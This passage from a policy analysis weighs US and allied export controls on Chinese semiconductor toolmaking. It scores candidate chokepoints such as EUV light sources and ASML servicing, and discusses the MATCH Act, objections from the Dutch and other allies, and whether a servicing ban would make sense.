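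There is less disagreement about pumps. Chinese toolmakers prefer imported ones, but several countries make them, thousands of ordinary factories buy them, and Chinese suppliers are improving.

Servicing is the most disputed of the four. The American Enterprise Institute says the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and McGuire doubts that China could keep them running without ASML. Others think a Chinese company could take over the work. The best evidence would be the record of an advanced fab that ran immersion scanners for years without ASML's help, but nobody has published one.

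In the table, a score of 3 means a candidate does very well as a chokepoint on that test, and 0 means it fails. The scores are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and a well-informed official could easily change several by a point.

| Test | Light source | Chuck | Pump | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool needs it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Substitutes are poor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
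| Few suppliers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| China would be slow to develop its own | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard to stockpile | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Easy to enforce | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total without allies** | **15** | **11** | **6** | **16** |
| Allies likely to cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, allies counted once** | **17** | **13** | **6** | **16** |
| **Total, allies counted three times** | **21** | **17** | **6** | **16** |

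The light source and the chuck score 2 on cooperation because Japan is the main ally that would have to agree. Japan has matched some American controls on tools, but whether it would do the same for components is largely untested. Servicing scores 0 because the Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. Pumps score 0 because Britain, Germany and Japan would all have to join.

An official who thinks Washington can force ASML to comply might ignore allied cooperation, which would put servicing first. If cooperation counts as much as any other test, the light source moves ahead of servicing. An official who expects controls imposed on unwilling allies to fail might count cooperation three times as much, which would drop servicing to third, behind both the light source and the chuck.

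The identity of Aishengna's light source supplier could matter as much as the weights. If the light sources turn out to be Chinese and reliable, the scores for substitutes and for speed of development might each fall from 2 to 1. The light source would then total 15 with allies counted once, and servicing would rank first. Identifying the supplier is therefore probably more useful than refining all the scores for pumps.

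Adding up scores lets a candidate make up for failing one test by doing well on others, even when passing that test is necessary. Etchers need pumps, for example, but a ban on pumps isn't useful if nobody can enforce it. Officials could instead rule out anything that scores 0 on a necessary test. That would remove pumps. It would also remove servicing, unless the United States could stop the work without Dutch help, for instance by withholding American spare parts.

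### Choosing an instrument for each channel

Even a perfect list of components would not deal with know-how that travels by other routes. Each route calls for a different instrument.

| Channel | Most suitable instrument | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Buying components | Component controls shared by the supplier countries | Resale, second-hand parts and parts with many ordinary uses |
| Taking tools apart | Country-wide controls on tools China doesn't yet have | Machines already in China |
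| Copying drawings, recipes or software | Technical-data controls that also cover toolmakers' suppliers | Insiders willing to break the law |
| Buying a foreign toolmaker | Investment screening | Companies with Chinese owners already, such as Mattson |
| Learning on the job abroad | Deemed-export licences for a few sensitive designs | Experience that engineers take home |
| Learning from service engineers | Servicing licences | Skills that fab staff already have |

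Technical-data controls give prosecutors another charge to bring and companies a reason to limit who can open a file. They won't stop a determined thief, and good cyber security probably prevents more theft than a licence requirement does. The South Korean cases suggest that the controls should also cover suppliers who hold a toolmaker's drawings, because some of Semes's designs leaked from its suppliers.

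Deemed-export rules are the one instrument that officials might do well to narrow. Requiring a licence could be worth the delay for an engineer who would see the design of an EUV light source, but not for one working on the frame of an ordinary etcher. If the rules covered only engineers with access to designs like the light source, officials could decide those cases faster, and the other engineers would have one less reason to leave.

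Servicing licences can carry conditions. For example, officials could let ASML replace a worn laser only if its own staff do the work, keep the diagnostic software and take the old part away. Officials would also learn from the licence applications which fabs run which scanners and what goes wrong with them, information they would stop receiving under a complete ban.

None of these instruments works well against a retired Dutch engineer taking a job in Shenzhen. The 2022 US rule covers only US persons, and few democracies would let officials decide where a retiree may work. ASML might do better to keep its most knowledgeable retirees on as paid consultants. Export controls also can't stop Chinese fabs from helping Chinese toolmakers.

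### Three rival priorities

Khan's approach in 2021 was to control an item only if China couldn't make it and every country that did would join the controls. The Dutch government wants something similar today. It favours case-by-case licensing and voluntary cooperation over blanket bans, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Controls shared by every producing country leave little room for backfilling and are more likely to last, because allied officials have agreed to enforce them.

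The main objection is that agreement takes too long. The American Enterprise Institute points out that the Netherlands, Japan and the United States reached an informal deal in January 2023, but the Dutch did not extend their controls to more scanners until September 2024. Chinese fabs stocked up in the meantime. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the MATCH Act, because the House amendment could give Chinese buyers up to 300 days' notice before American rules covered allied companies.

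In testimony, McGuire calls for much broader controls, with country-wide restrictions on all tools that can help make advanced chips and comprehensive restrictions on every advanced Chinese fab and toolmaker. McGuire argues that blacklists can't keep up with China's pace of construction and complicated company structures. McGuire would also suspend allies' exemptions from American rules until their own rules match. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP takes a similar position. According to Zhang, the chairman and two others called on Congress in November 2026 to pass the MATCH Act.

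Country-wide bans would be simpler to enforce than lists of named companies, and Lam's sales to companies that had not yet been blacklisted show why McGuire distrusts such lists. The plan's weakness is that it treats very different items alike. A ban on immersion scanners denies China a machine it can barely make, but a ban on an etcher that NAURA can nearly match may mostly send NAURA more customers. McGuire would probably answer that the stakes are too high to risk leaving something out.

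The American Enterprise Institute would start with immersion scanners. Its plan would define restricted scanners by capabilities such as how accurately they align one layer with the next, because a buyer can claim to want a machine for older chips and then use it for advanced ones. Officials would normally refuse to let these scanners into China, and allied governments would stop companies from servicing those already there. Controls on components would come in a later law. The institute concedes that China could try to import a scanner in pieces, but says assembling one is much harder than buying it whole.

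This order makes sense for a finished scanner, but the institute's own figures suggest that a sales ban would do little to limit AI chips soon. It estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, each able to make up to 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, some of which need several passes, so suppose that each wafer needs 100:

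$$\frac{90 \times 2.4 \text{ million}}{100} \approx 2.2 \text{ million wafers a year}$$

If a wafer holds 60 large chips and only 20 per cent of them work, the scanners' theoretical output is about 26 million working chips. The institute puts Huawei's target for 2026 at 1.6 million. Real scanners stop for repairs and also make other kinds of chip, but even a tenth of the theoretical output would exceed that target. Something other than scanners must therefore be mostly limiting Huawei's production, such as memory, other tools or the number of finished fabs.

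IO+ adds that the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stored enough scanners for three years of expansion. Banning new sales could still matter a great deal after that, but reducing China's output of advanced chips in the next two or three years requires other measures. The most obvious is restricting servicing.

### Objections from allies and industry

The Dutch object above all to Washington making decisions for them. Their government called the act's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers to argue that the act could undermine the advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider,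 2026) reported on 5 December that the prime minister would appeal to Congress directly.

There is opposition in Germany too, where Zeiss and Trumpf make parts for ASML's scanners. According to IO+, critics including Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, think selective enforcement could erode European trust. They complain that Washington wants to restrict a Dutch company while Nvidia still sells some AI chips to China. That complaint would be much weaker if Congress passed the whole package, which Eastland reports also includes a bill that would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips for at least 18 months.

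Supporters reply that they would prefer an agreement. The U.S. Senate bill describes a diplomatic deal as the best and most sustainable path, and both versions of the legislation would let officials lift American controls once an ally had its own. But a government negotiating under threat, with a 240-day deadline, may do only the minimum required. Dutch officials would also have to enforce the rules, and could do so slowly.

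The next objection is that toolmakers would lose money they need for research. ASML's finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+. That seems too high for servicing alone, because ASML expects only about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and servicing would have to make up nearly three quarters of those sales. The estimate probably includes lost scanner sales. Hindustan Times notes that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China even more than ASML does.

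In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Tiahrt (2026) compares the act to the satellite controls of 1998. Those controls led foreign companies to sell satellites without American parts, which they advertised as "ITAR-free" after the US rules on arms exports. This warning applies well to components such as pumps and valves, which other countries already make. It applies less well to scanners, because a rival would have to replace Cymer's light source and every chip made with American technology. Losing sales in China also hurts equipment makers less while chipmakers elsewhere are buying. The share of ASML's revenue that comes from China fell by about a third in a year, and the company showed no sign of a crisis.

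China could also retaliate. Beijing denounced the measures in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The American Enterprise Institute agrees that retaliation is likely but considers the measures worth it. But if Beijing acted against European companies, as analysts told IO+ it might, the Dutch would be harmed because of an American law they had opposed.

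A ban on most immersion scanners could also raise the price of ordinary chips. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and Hindustan Times says it couldn't expand that production without new scanners. Existing fabs could keep running, and both versions of the act exempt fabs in China that foreign companies already own and run, so supply would probably grow more slowly over several years. McGuire mostly agrees about this effect but sees it as an advantage, because China could otherwise come to dominate older chips and use that position to disrupt other countries' supply chains.

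### Should ASML stop servicing scanners in China?

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a servicing ban, says it could make Huawei's existing scanners obsolete within a few years. IO+ reports that Chinese fabs' yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months of a ban. The American Enterprise Institute warns that without a ban, China's machines could keep running indefinitely, which would undermine the other restrictions.

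The strongest warning against a ban comes from an essay by @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer. It estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion. If ASML left, Aishengna could take over their maintenance, dismantle some of them and, above all, collect the data they produce, which even the fabs that run them can't see. Hindustan Times adds that Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff. On this view, a ban would give China's weakest toolmaking sector the access to scanners, data and staff that it lacks.

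This warning is partly convincing. A toolmaker servicing hundreds of working scanners would learn much faster than one with a few prototypes, for the same reason that etchers improve faster in fabs than in laboratories. ASML's local staff would also bring experience that isn't recorded in drawings. If Aishengna could take over quickly, servicing might score only 1 for substitutes and 1 for speed of development. Its total would then fall from 16 to 13, behind the light source even for an official who ignores the allies.

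But the essay probably overstates how much Aishengna would gain. Chinese engineers can already take apart old ASML machines, and doing so hasn't taught them how to make optics like Zeiss's. Scanner data would help engineers who can interpret it and change the design, but they would still need spare lenses and lasers. ASML might also be able to lock or remove some of its software before leaving, though it hasn't said so publicly. The essay argues that China won't develop advanced lithography quickly, and a few hundred ageing scanners without a reliable supply of parts may not speed that up as much as the essay suggests.

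The effect of a ban depends largely on whether the scanners fail before Aishengna learns to maintain them. If most fail within 18 months and Aishengna needs five years to learn, China would lose several years of advanced production. If Aishengna can keep most of them running from the start, China would lose little output and gain a much better toolmaker. People who expect the next few years to decide the competition in AI will accept more risk of strengthening Aishengna than people who care most about China's position in 2040.

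A licence requirement would let officials test a servicing ban before committing to it. They could first refuse licences for servicing at one or two advanced fabs and watch output there, while ASML's engineers stayed at the others. Chinese companies would also learn from the trial, and SMIC could move its best technicians to the affected fabs. But if the scanners there were still running well after two years, officials would know that a wider ban was a bad idea, and ASML would still have people in most of the fabs.
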